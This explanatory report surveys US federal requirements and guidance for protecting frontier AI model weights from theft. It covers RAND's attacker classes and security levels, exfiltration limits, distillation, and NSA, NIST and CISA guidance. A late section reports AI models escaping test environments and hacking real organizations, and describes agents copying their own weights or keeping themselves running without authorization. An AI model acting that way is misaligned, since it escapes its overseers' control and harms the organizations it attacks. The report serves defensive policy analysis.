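# US Federal Security Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

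## Model weights, their likely thieves and RAND's five security levels

Federal security requirements for frontier AI developers are the laws, contract terms, directives and guidance that the US government uses to try to prevent theft of the country's most capable AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Most of the documents date from 2023 or later. Some bind companies that sell to the military, others bind only government agencies, and many are not binding. They are also written with different thieves in mind, from lone hackers to foreign intelligence services.

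The thief usually wants the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, a trade-press article from Fierce Network, describes weights, in what it calls a gross oversimplification, as the inputs that determine how strongly a model connects one thing with another. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

### Why a stolen copy is so useful

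*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written for the US research organization RAND by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, is the fullest public account of the problem. It starts with costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model, the report estimates, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are old, but the gap between them makes theft worthwhile, because whoever copies the weights gets the benefit of all the expensive computing, data and research that went into them. The thief still needs machines to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure it had before training), though an expert may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

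A thief who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A company can watch how customers use its model, block accounts and filter answers because the model runs on machines it controls. It can do none of this on the thief's machines, where the thief can also train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The loss is also permanent. A company can change leaked passwords, but every copy of a set of weights is complete and works without the original. By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. RAND's report leaves aside models whose developers publish the weights, because guarding one copy is pointless once anyone can download another.

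Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. Terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who use a model never need to read the raw files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the techniques and know-how behind models, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It gave this know-how five levels of its own and renamed the older levels for weights from SL1–SL5 to WSL1–WSL5, so readers may see either set of initials.

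Distillation imitates a model without copying its weights. A distiller sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. No file leaves the developer's servers, and the distiller may well be a paying customer. The resulting model may be worse than the original, and the distiller has to pay to train it. RAND nevertheless includes distillation among its attack routes, along with model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from a model's outputs. Encrypting the weights or guarding the data center does not stop distillation, so the developer has to stop it where customers query the model, for instance by capping the number of answers one account can get. A rule about how weights are stored may therefore have no effect on distillation.

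### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND built its scheme from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It first sorted attacks by the attacker's resources into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. It then compiled 38 attack routes in nine groups, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND included a route if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

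The experts next judged how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with only commonplace protection. These scores guided the choice of security measures. A measure against a route generally belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals can miss them. The scores are informed judgments. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND's report describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages.

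The overview tables for the five levels list roughly 165 measures: 26 at SL1, about 40 at each of SL2, SL3 and SL4, and 17 more at SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 would have to carry out every measure. RAND also identified eight urgent priorities, including gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Most of the eight are feasible within about a year.

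The attacker classes and the levels match one to one. The figures are approximate upper limits on the resources available to an operation in each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | 1 person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | 1 broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
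| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit the scale badly. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access, and RAND put the two in the same category because defending against either takes a comparable investment. States appear in two categories. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most, with up to 100 times the budget. An official who asks developers to withstand "nation-state actors" has not specified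 which category they mean, and the cost of defense differs enormously between the two.

SL1 consists of reputable cloud hosting, multifactor login and regular software updates, and RAND considered it inadequate against all but the most trivial attackers. At SL2 the weights stay on servers rather than employees' laptops, and outside reviewers examine the company's security. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and the company follows NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for government contractors. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a processor is working on them. At SL5 the weights receive protection equivalent to that for the government's Top Secret compartmented information and stay on a completely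 isolated network except when the model is serving customers. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. The necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Work on them has begun, and the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with requirements for AI data centers, appeared in 2026. RAND says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system for which someone could plausibly make that claim.

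The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but less about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Anyone drafting a federal rule will find it easier to adopt RAND's definitions of the upper levels than its lists of measures for them.

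RAND did not say which models need which level, and it did not present its lists of security measures as a complete standard or a compliance regime. It defines each level, from SL1 to SL5, by the attacker the level is meant to stop, and the measures serve as a benchmark for reaching that level. NIST's control baselines, the standard sets of security measures for federal systems, are based instead on the harm a breach would do. A government that wanted to require RAND's levels would need to add a rule matching models to levels and a way to check developers' claims. RAND has since proposed compliance models for checking those claims.

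### What the agencies can do

Six federal bodies come up again and again, and their powers over a private AI developer are mostly modest.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) can advise developers, and the office described in NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* concentrates on national security systems, meaning federal systems for intelligence, military command and similar work, and on the companies that supply the military.
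- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can set standards but cannot enforce them; its AI work, according to NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page with a recently changed title, consists of research, testing, guidelines and standards.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, can test frontier models and advise their developers, who take part voluntarily.
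- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, can give orders to civilian federal agencies about their own systems and can advise everybody else.
- The Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, can control exports, and so can decide which technology may go to which countries and buyers.
- The Pentagon can buy, and can make security a condition of the purchase.

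The Pentagon's power is the most direct of these, but it applies only to companies that want military customers.

### Which documents bind a developer

A statute is a law that Congress has enacted, normally with the president's signature, and it can bind any developer it covers. A bill may be worded exactly like a statute, but it binds nobody until Congress enacts it. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. It can also bind private companies and carry penalties, but the agency can later amend or withdraw it.

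Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines executive orders, the best-known kind of presidential directive, as directives that require officials within the executive branch to take or stop some action. For example, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directs agencies to harden the government's own infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that CISA's work is part of a set of tasks ranging from new cybersecurity guidance to a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Such an order affects developers when agencies respond by changing what they buy, writing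 a regulation or asking for cooperation.

A contract clause binds the company that signs the contract, and often its subcontractors. Guidance is advice that a developer may ignore without breaking any law, but it can become binding. For example, NIST publishes Special Publication 800-171 as recommended requirements, and the Pentagon makes them compulsory for many suppliers by writing them into contracts. It is therefore worth checking whether a statute, regulation or contract refers to a piece of guidance.

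### New names since September 2026

Several of the offices and projects changed their names in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Executive agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order does not change the wording of statutes.

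The order's term "Super Intelligence" covers the same technology as "artificial intelligence". Its definition refers back to the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which can include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, and a reader who assumes that meaning in a federal document will badly misjudge its scope. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the wording may change again.

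The NSA founded its AI Security Center in 2023, and by late 2026 its website listed the office as the Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST retitled its topic page but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework there under its old name. Giella found both the old and new terms on a State Department page and in an Energy Department announcement in early December. The old term persists outside the executive branch. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep it, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not adopt the new one for AI in general. A search for federal documents on AI security should therefore cover both names.

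## How to test whether a federal document sets a graded protection level

A graded protection level is one of several ordered sets of security requirements, with a rule for deciding which models need which set. A reader can test whether a document sets one by asking six questions in order. The questions on weights and on levels have yes-or-no answers. For the other four, a "clear yes" means the text gives an answer a developer could act on.

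| Question | Clear yes | Partial yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it cover weights? | It names model weights as something to protect | It covers "AI systems" or "sensitive data", and readers must infer that weights count | It covers something else, such as an agency's own networks |
| 2. What puts a model in scope? | A test the developer can apply, such as a score on a named evaluation | A loose phrase such as "advanced models", or a threshold the developer cannot see | No criterion |
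| 3. Which attacker must the developer withstand? | One with a stated staff, budget, time and starting access | A label such as "sophisticated adversaries", or a description that leaves out some of these details | None; the text only lists measures |
| 4. Are there ordered levels, with a rule assigning models to them? | Two or more levels and an assignment rule | Levels without an assignment rule | One requirement or list for everybody |
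| 5. How does a developer show compliance? | A specified test or outside assessment with a pass mark | The developer's own declaration, or a test without a pass mark | No method |
| 6. Whom does it bind? | Named parties, under a statute, regulation or contract | Only agencies, or companies only after another document adopts it | Nobody; it is advice |

A reader worried about weight theft can stop if the document does not cover model weights. The document sets a graded protection level if it defines levels of protection. If it also describes an attacker for each level, the levels are attacker-based, like RAND's SL1 to SL5. Compliance and binding force do not affect that classification, but they largely determine whether a developer will change anything.

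Anthropic's policy shows how a rule can assign models to protection levels. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Its earlier models were under the lower ASL-2 standard, which is meant to stop opportunistic thieves. A model moves up when it reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction. It also moves up if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below the threshold, as with Opus 4. A federal rule would need a similar default, because otherwise a developer could stay at the lower level by delaying tests.

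### An example developer

Larkfield AI, a hypothetical company, has one frontier model, three data centers and one Pentagon contract. It trains the model in the first center, serves commercial customers from the second and does its Pentagon work in the third. Each center holds a full copy of the weights. A rule that applies to Larkfield only through its contract might protect only the copy used for Pentagon work, and a thief could still get the full weights by stealing either of the other two.

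### Why a listed measure is not yet a level

Suppose a rule requires Larkfield to "limit outgoing transfers" from the machines that hold the weights. Larkfield's model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes. Transferring them out would take about 27 minutes over a connection limited to 10 gigabits a second, or about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second.

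Both limits satisfy the rule, although one is a hundred times tighter than the other. Even the tighter limit helps only if someone is monitoring for theft, because a theft that began under it at six on a Friday evening would be over by about two on Sunday afternoon. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind with ASL-3 and pairs them with security systems that detect unusually heavy traffic and can block the transfer. The company hopes eventually to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed.

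RAND's benchmark for SL4 gives an example of a far lower limit. The total data leaving over all connections in a year may not exceed about 5 percent of the size of the weights, and hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, enforces this. For Larkfield, the limit is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 25 kilobits a second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Copy at 4 bits per parameter (0.5 terabytes) |
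|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 5 percent of the full copy a year | 20 years | 5 years |

The last column matters because models still work decently with only four bits per parameter. RAND also suggests that a thief might sometimes get dangerous capabilities from just a quarter of the parameters. It advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. On that assumption, Larkfield's yearly allowance falls from 100 gigabytes to 10.

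Percentages can mislead too, because a lower limit doesn't always mean a stricter level. The 1 percent a year mentioned in the SL3 benchmark applies to only one of several ways in which staff may work with the weights, while the 5 percent at SL4 covers every connection to the outside. RAND says the SL4 threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about the whole approach. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and burdened legitimate users little, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

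A protection level has to cover all the routes that a given attacker could plausibly use. The transfer rule limits only the network route, so it would not be a level even if its figure were exact and well chosen. An employee could still walk out with a drive, and strong protection on one route does not make up for a gap on another.

### Two invented rules

"Encrypt weights and limit access" is a plausible but invented rule. It clearly covers weights, but the answer is no for scope, attacker, levels and compliance. It would bind Larkfield if it appeared in a contract, but nobody if it appeared in a guide.

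Almost any developer could claim to follow a document that requires encryption and limited access without saying how strict either must be. RAND's benchmarks call for encryption both at SL1, where a best effort is enough, and at SL4, where the weights must stay protected even while a processor is using them. Access limits vary just as widely. The SL3 benchmark allows 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them under an output limit. A developer could open the files to 2,000 employees, shut out the rest, and truthfully report that it limits access.

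The other invented rule reads: "Withstand a team of 100 with $10 million and a year, shown by an annual test attack." On the attacker, the answer is a partial yes. The staff, budget and time match those for OC4, RAND's class for the standard operations of leading state groups, but the rule does not specify the team's starting access. It also does not mention weights or define which models are in scope, and it has only one level. On compliance, the answer is also a partial yes, because the rule prescribes a test but no pass mark. Larkfield could not tell whether it fails when the testers get into its office network or only when they steal the weights.

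Besides starting access, the description omits an OC4 group's vast existing infrastructure and the help it gets from a state, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The group has also paid for many of its hacking tools before the operation starts, so $10 million buys it more than it would buy a testing firm.

Larkfield would also have difficulty running the test as written, because each annual test would occupy 100 people for a full year. A shorter test would have to give the testers a head start. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Someone would still have to decide how much of a head start makes up for the shorter testing time.

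A longer version of the rule, also invented, would set graded levels: "Developers must protect the weights of any model scoring above 80 on the named evaluation against a team of 100 with $10 million and a year, and the weights of every other model against a team of ten with $1 million and six months." This version covers weights, has two ordered levels and assigns every model to one of them, without listing any security measures. It would still need to specify the attackers' starting access and a pass mark, and it would need a legal basis.

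### Common misreadings

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains low-, moderate- and high-impact sets of controls, graded by potential harm rather than by the strength of the attacker. NIST expects agencies to combine these categories with separate information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk. A pension payment system might be high impact even if only petty criminals ever attacked it, and a foreign intelligence service might put great effort into a low-impact system because it offers a way into something more valuable. An agency may well have added controls against a strong attacker, since NIST treats the baselines as a starting point and counts specific, credible threat information as a reason to adjust them, but you can't tell from the impact label alone whether it did.

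A reader of the same publication can easily mistake advice for an obligation. Federal law and policy require a minimum set of NIST's security controls for federal information systems, with a separate regime for national security systems. Private companies may use the baselines voluntarily, but a system that a contractor operates for an agency can also be a federal information system. If Larkfield ran such a system for a civilian agency, the minimum controls would be mandatory for that system and optional for its commercial servers. The word "shall" is not enough to show that a document is mandatory, because in a voluntary standard it states what a company must do to claim that it meets the standard.

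Readers also mistake a named attacker for a protection level. Consider another invented sentence: "Foreign intelligence services target AI developers, which should therefore use strong access controls." The threat from intelligence services is the reason for the advice, but the advice is only to use strong access controls. Larkfield could follow this advice using controls that would delay a capable intelligence service by less than a day. A named attacker defines a requirement only if the developer is out of compliance when that attacker would probably succeed.

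### Assets other than weights

A document could get a clear yes on all six questions and still leave some of Larkfield's most valuable secrets exposed, including algorithmic insights (the know-how behind its models). A 20-kilobyte note about a new training method would take about six seconds to send under the 25-kilobit limit described above.

The theft of algorithmic insights can be a serious loss. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance by half roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief immediate use of one model, but a stolen insight can be applied to every model the thief trains afterwards, if they have the computers, data and engineers.

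In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, that match the same classes of attacker as those for weights. They drew on 20 experts and found 44 attack routes. Six are specific to insights, including risks from former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts were most worried about spying through people, which technical controls alone cannot prevent.

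Because insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and memories, their levels rely heavily on dividing knowledge into compartments:

- ISL1 adds only a few measures to the basic protections for weights, such as systems that detect intruders.
- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- ISL3 introduces formal compartments, each with its own list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreements.
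- At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy who gets hired can reach only one area of research.
- At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The benchmark also includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site.

The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

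On the six-question test, the insight levels get only a partial yes to the question about levels, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organization decide which insights deserve which protection. They also let a developer choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. If Larkfield did this, "Larkfield meets level 4" would be true of its weights but not its research. A rule that uses such levels therefore has to name the asset along with the number. Protecting insights still requires suitable protection for the weights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques that went into them.

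## Protecting weights with the NSA's joint guidance

Since April 2024, the NSA has advised organizations on protecting AI systems, including their weights, through its AI Security Center, which it founded in September 2023. NSA (2024) gave the center four jobs: detecting and countering vulnerabilities in AI, building partnerships with industry, researchers and some foreign governments, promoting good security practice, and keeping the agency ahead of its adversaries' techniques. On its web page, the center describes its goal as defending "the Nation's AI" through collaboration that draws on intelligence. A developer might therefore learn things from the center that it could not find out alone. None of the four jobs involves inspecting developers or giving them orders.

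The AI center began as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's unit for working with private companies. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency was regrouping around five missions, one of them AI, and that the parent unit's future was unclear. The AI center has kept publishing under its new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center.

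### How the agencies issue a joint sheet

Much of the center's advice appears in joint Cybersecurity Information Sheets, which several agencies write and publish under their seals. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the center worked on its first sheet with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2025) lists the same partners, except Canada, for the sheet on data security. The partners can also publish the advice in their own countries. For example, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) presents the data sheet to New Zealand readers as guidance that their own agency co-wrote.

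*Deploying AI Systems Securely* expands the deployment and operation parts of a 2023 guide by the UK's cyber security agency and its partners, and refers readers to that guide for design and development. The sheet therefore contains little for frontier developers about training runs and experiments, although copies of the weights exist well before a model reaches customers.

### Who should use "Deploying AI Systems Securely"

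The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is intended for organizations that run AI systems "designed and developed by another entity" on their own premises or in a private cloud. In its announcement, the NSA mentions owners of national security systems and defense companies in particular, but adds that the advice is useful to anyone bringing AI into a managed environment. The guidance does not cover organizations that only use a model hosted by somebody else.

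Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with three data centers, lets a military contractor run its model on the contractor's own servers. The contractor now holds a fourth full copy of the weights, and the agencies wrote their guidance for organizations like it. Under the guidance, the contractor should require Larkfield to provide a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how, and then choose its protections based on those threats.

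Larkfield can apply the same measures in its own data centers, but it would have to write its own threat model, and the sheet does not specify which attackers to include.

### What each measure stops

**Access control.** The agencies recommend limiting access to the weights to a set of privileged users under two-person control and two-person integrity, so that nobody can handle them alone. One bribed engineer or one stolen password would then not be enough to take Larkfield's weights, though two engineers working together could still take them. Unlike RAND's SL3 benchmark, the sheet sets no maximum number of privileged users. The programs that answer customers also load the weights automatically, so an attacker who takes over one of them gets around the two-person rule. The sheet's other access measures make such a takeover harder. They include phishing-resistant logins, role-based permissions,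 and dedicated workstations for administrators.

Organizations should encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without releasing it. Someone who steals a drive then gets only encrypted data. Encryption stops protecting the weights once the system decrypts them to run the model, so an intruder on the serving machines may be able to read them. RAND's SL4 benchmark addresses this gap with confidential computing, which the 2024 sheet does not mention.

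The sheet does not name an encryption algorithm for stored data either. That choice may need review, because the NSA has told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" a switch to stronger encryption. According to Raw Story's *NSA 'red alert' sets off mass freakout over 'nuclear secrets' threat* (2026), the agency cited discoveries by leading AI companies.

The agencies also recommend archiving an encrypted copy of every release and storing the keys separately. An archive helps an organization detect tampering and restore a clean version, but it is also another copy to guard. Larkfield would have to reconcile the archive with RAND's advice to gather all copies on a few monitored systems.

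**Isolated storage.** The sheet suggests keeping weights in a protected vault, a separate and highly restricted network zone, or a hardware security module. These modules usually hold keys and other small secrets, so the vault or the zone is more realistic for Larkfield's 2 terabytes. Either would put another barrier in front of an intruder who had reached the office network. But isolating the stored copy doesn't protect the working copies, which have to be on machines that process customers' requests.

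The agencies also recommend hardware protections "as feasible", such as switching off communication functions that a machine does not need. They recommend guarding against emanations and side channels too. These are physical signals, such as radio noise or power use, that can reveal what a computer is doing, and capable intelligence services are more likely to exploit them than ordinary criminals are. An organization can still skip shielding if it decides that shielding isn't feasible.

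**Narrow interfaces.** Other software queries a model through an application programming interface, or API. The agencies recommend that the API return only the data a task requires. Larkfield might, for instance, withhold the exact probabilities its model assigns to each possible next word, which are useful for reconstructing weights from outputs. Distillation would still be possible because it needs only ordinary answers. The agencies say this measure is meant to hinder "model inversion", which the NSA's 2025 data sheet defines as recovering details of the training data, so it may protect the data more than the weights.

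**Monitoring.** The sheet advises operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, watch for repetitive or very frequent queries, and use software that flags unusual behavior by staff. These measures could expose someone distilling the model or a careless insider. The sheet does not recommend a cap on outgoing data. For major incidents, it recommends being able to block suspicious users or cut all *inbound* connections, but stolen weights leave through outbound ones. Its general advice to contain intrusions quickly arguably covers outbound traffic too, but Larkfield should include an outbound cutoff in its own plan.

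The agencies tell readers to adapt all these measures to their "specific use cases and threat profiles", since attackers differ in skill. The guidance has no rule for doing this, so two companies with equally capable models could make opposite decisions about two-person control or shielded hardware.

### What "AI Data Security" adds

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily operations, including defense companies, civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers three risks: unreliable data suppliers, deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. It mentions that an attacker might alter model parameters, but theft of weights is not one of the three risks.

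Larkfield could still treat its weights as sensitive data and follow the encryption advice, which is more specific than the 2024 sheet's. The agencies recommend encrypting data with AES-256 and protecting it in storage, in transit and during processing. For storage, they recommend devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic modules. They describe Security Level 3 from the previous version of that standard as robust, but let each organization choose its level. The levels rate the module itself, and even a highly rated module will decrypt the weights for an intruder who has taken over an authorized account.

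Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, which an attacker can poison by buying expired addresses and replacing their content. In the data sheet, the agencies estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that $60 was enough in one case. Both sums are within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker class. There is no comparable estimate for stealing a model.

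Another joint sheet covers the AI supply chain. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, it is for organizations that deploy or buy AI. It recommends trusted sources, integrity checks and registries of verified models. With an integrity check, a buyer can detect changes to a model but can't tell whether someone has copied it.

### Guidance for frontier developers in 2026

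In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI addressed American AI companies directly, without allied co-signers, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms allegedly used resellers to get around regional restrictions and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked them.

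The advisory recommends three immediate actions. Developers should look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. They should also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with one another and with cloud companies. Altered answers could mislead a legitimate customer whom the developer wrongly suspects. The advisory is much more specific about attackers than the earlier sheets, but these actions do not protect the files that hold the weights.

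Model weights appear in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October. CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote it for NIST. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, which clearly includes frontier developers. Johnson (2026) explained in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that it followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Johnson called it the most detailed federal guidance on securing such environments.

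An AI agent could itself steal model weights. The document covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an outside attacker told it to take. Under the first of its ten practices, on technical controls, developers should find and restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate without authorization, especially channels for copying model weights. If an agent copied its weights to an outside server, shutting down the original test would not stop the copy.

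The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require. They also recommend routing network connections through a monitored gateway and, where possible, only to approved addresses. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently. At Larkfield, a strict gateway would also obstruct a human intruder who had broken into the test machines, though not an employee copying weights from another data center.

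### The six questions

The distillation advisory drops out at the first question. The other three documents compare as follows.

| Question | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | *AI Data Security* | *Key Practices* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Yes | Partial: they may count as sensitive data | Yes, against copying by AI agents |
| 2. Scope | Partial: systems made by others, especially in "high-threat, high-value" settings | Partial: a very broad definition of AI | Partial: "highly capable" agents |
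| 3. Attacker | Partial: labels such as "malicious cyber actors" | Partial: low-budget attackers, for poisoning | Partial: the agent itself, with no stated level of skill |
| 4. Levels | No | No, except for cryptographic modules | No |
| 5. Compliance | Partial: outside audits and test attacks, without a pass mark | Partial: a standard for storage devices, plus self-assessment | Partial: outside auditors and evaluators |
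| 6. Binds | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

None of the three sets a graded protection level for weights. A contract could make any of them binding, and the 2024 sheet advises organizations to consider security requirements when they draft contracts for AI products. Courts might use the guidance too. A post at Open Legal Blog Archive (2025) says the data sheet provides minimum security standards that may apply in later US litigation. That is one commentator's prediction, and a developer could argue that the sheet was written mainly for other organizations.

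### Uses and limits of voluntary guidance

Agencies can publish advice quickly. The AI Security Center released its first sheet about seven months after it opened, and the October 2026 practices came out in the autumn after the escapes. Allied signatures help companies that work in several countries, because their security teams can use one text rather than reconcile several. The documents are free, and anyone may share them.

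Much of the advice is familiar. The 2024 sheet follows CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections against the most common and damaging threats. In IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems*, Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, said that AI mostly amplifies existing security problems and that good data governance can largely deal with the new ones. A small defense contractor could have its existing IT staff carry out most of the sheet's advice.

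A frontier developer needs more than that minimum if it expects a leading state group to spend a year and $10 million on stealing its weights. It can use the 2024 sheet as a checklist, but must decide for itself how few people get access, how slowly data may leave and how hard the test attacks should be. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) object to leaving such decisions to companies and argue that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility. The NSA now has a statutory duty to publish guidance against theft, but that duty does not oblige developers to follow the guidance.

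## Protecting weights with NIST's secure-development and misuse-risk guidance

The NSA's 2024 sheet is mainly for organizations that run models made by others. In July 2024, NIST published two documents for developers in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. Special Publication (SP) 800-218A is a finished guide to developing AI models securely, with specific advice on weights. AI 800-1 is a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Under one of its objectives, a developer with weak security should stop development. Both documents are voluntary.

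### How SP 800-218A adds AI to the general framework

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) describes good practice for developing any kind of software. It deals mainly with code, whereas weights are data produced by training. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) adapts version 1.1 of the framework to AI.

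The framework consists of broad practices, each with several tasks. Booth and colleagues gave every task a priority of High, Medium or Low. Where AI raised new issues, they added recommendations (things a developer should do), considerations (things it should think about doing) and notes. They also added some new tasks. A developer needs both documents, because the supplement refers readers to the original for everything it leaves unchanged.

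Four tasks bear most directly on stolen weights, and all four have High priority.

| Task | Origin | Aim | Advice on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.1 | General framework | Store code so that only authorized people and programs can reach it | Treat weights like code; "Permit indirect access only"; consider preventing all human access |
| PS.1.3 | New | Protect weights from unauthorized access and modification | Store them apart from training data, monitor them, and add measures in proportion to the risk |
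| PO.5.3 | New | Watch development systems for suspicious activity | Monitor every component that hosts weights, with automatic alerts |
| PW.1.1 | General framework | Work out what could go wrong | Include theft of weights among the threats |

Indirect access presumably means that people work with the weights through other software. At Larkfield, for example, a researcher could submit an experiment to a program that loads the model and returns the results, but could not open or copy the files. Preventing all human access would be stricter than the NSA's two-person rule and RAND's SL3 benchmark, which lets 20 people copy the weights. But preventing all access is only a consideration, so Larkfield could decide against it after thinking about it and still follow the guidance.

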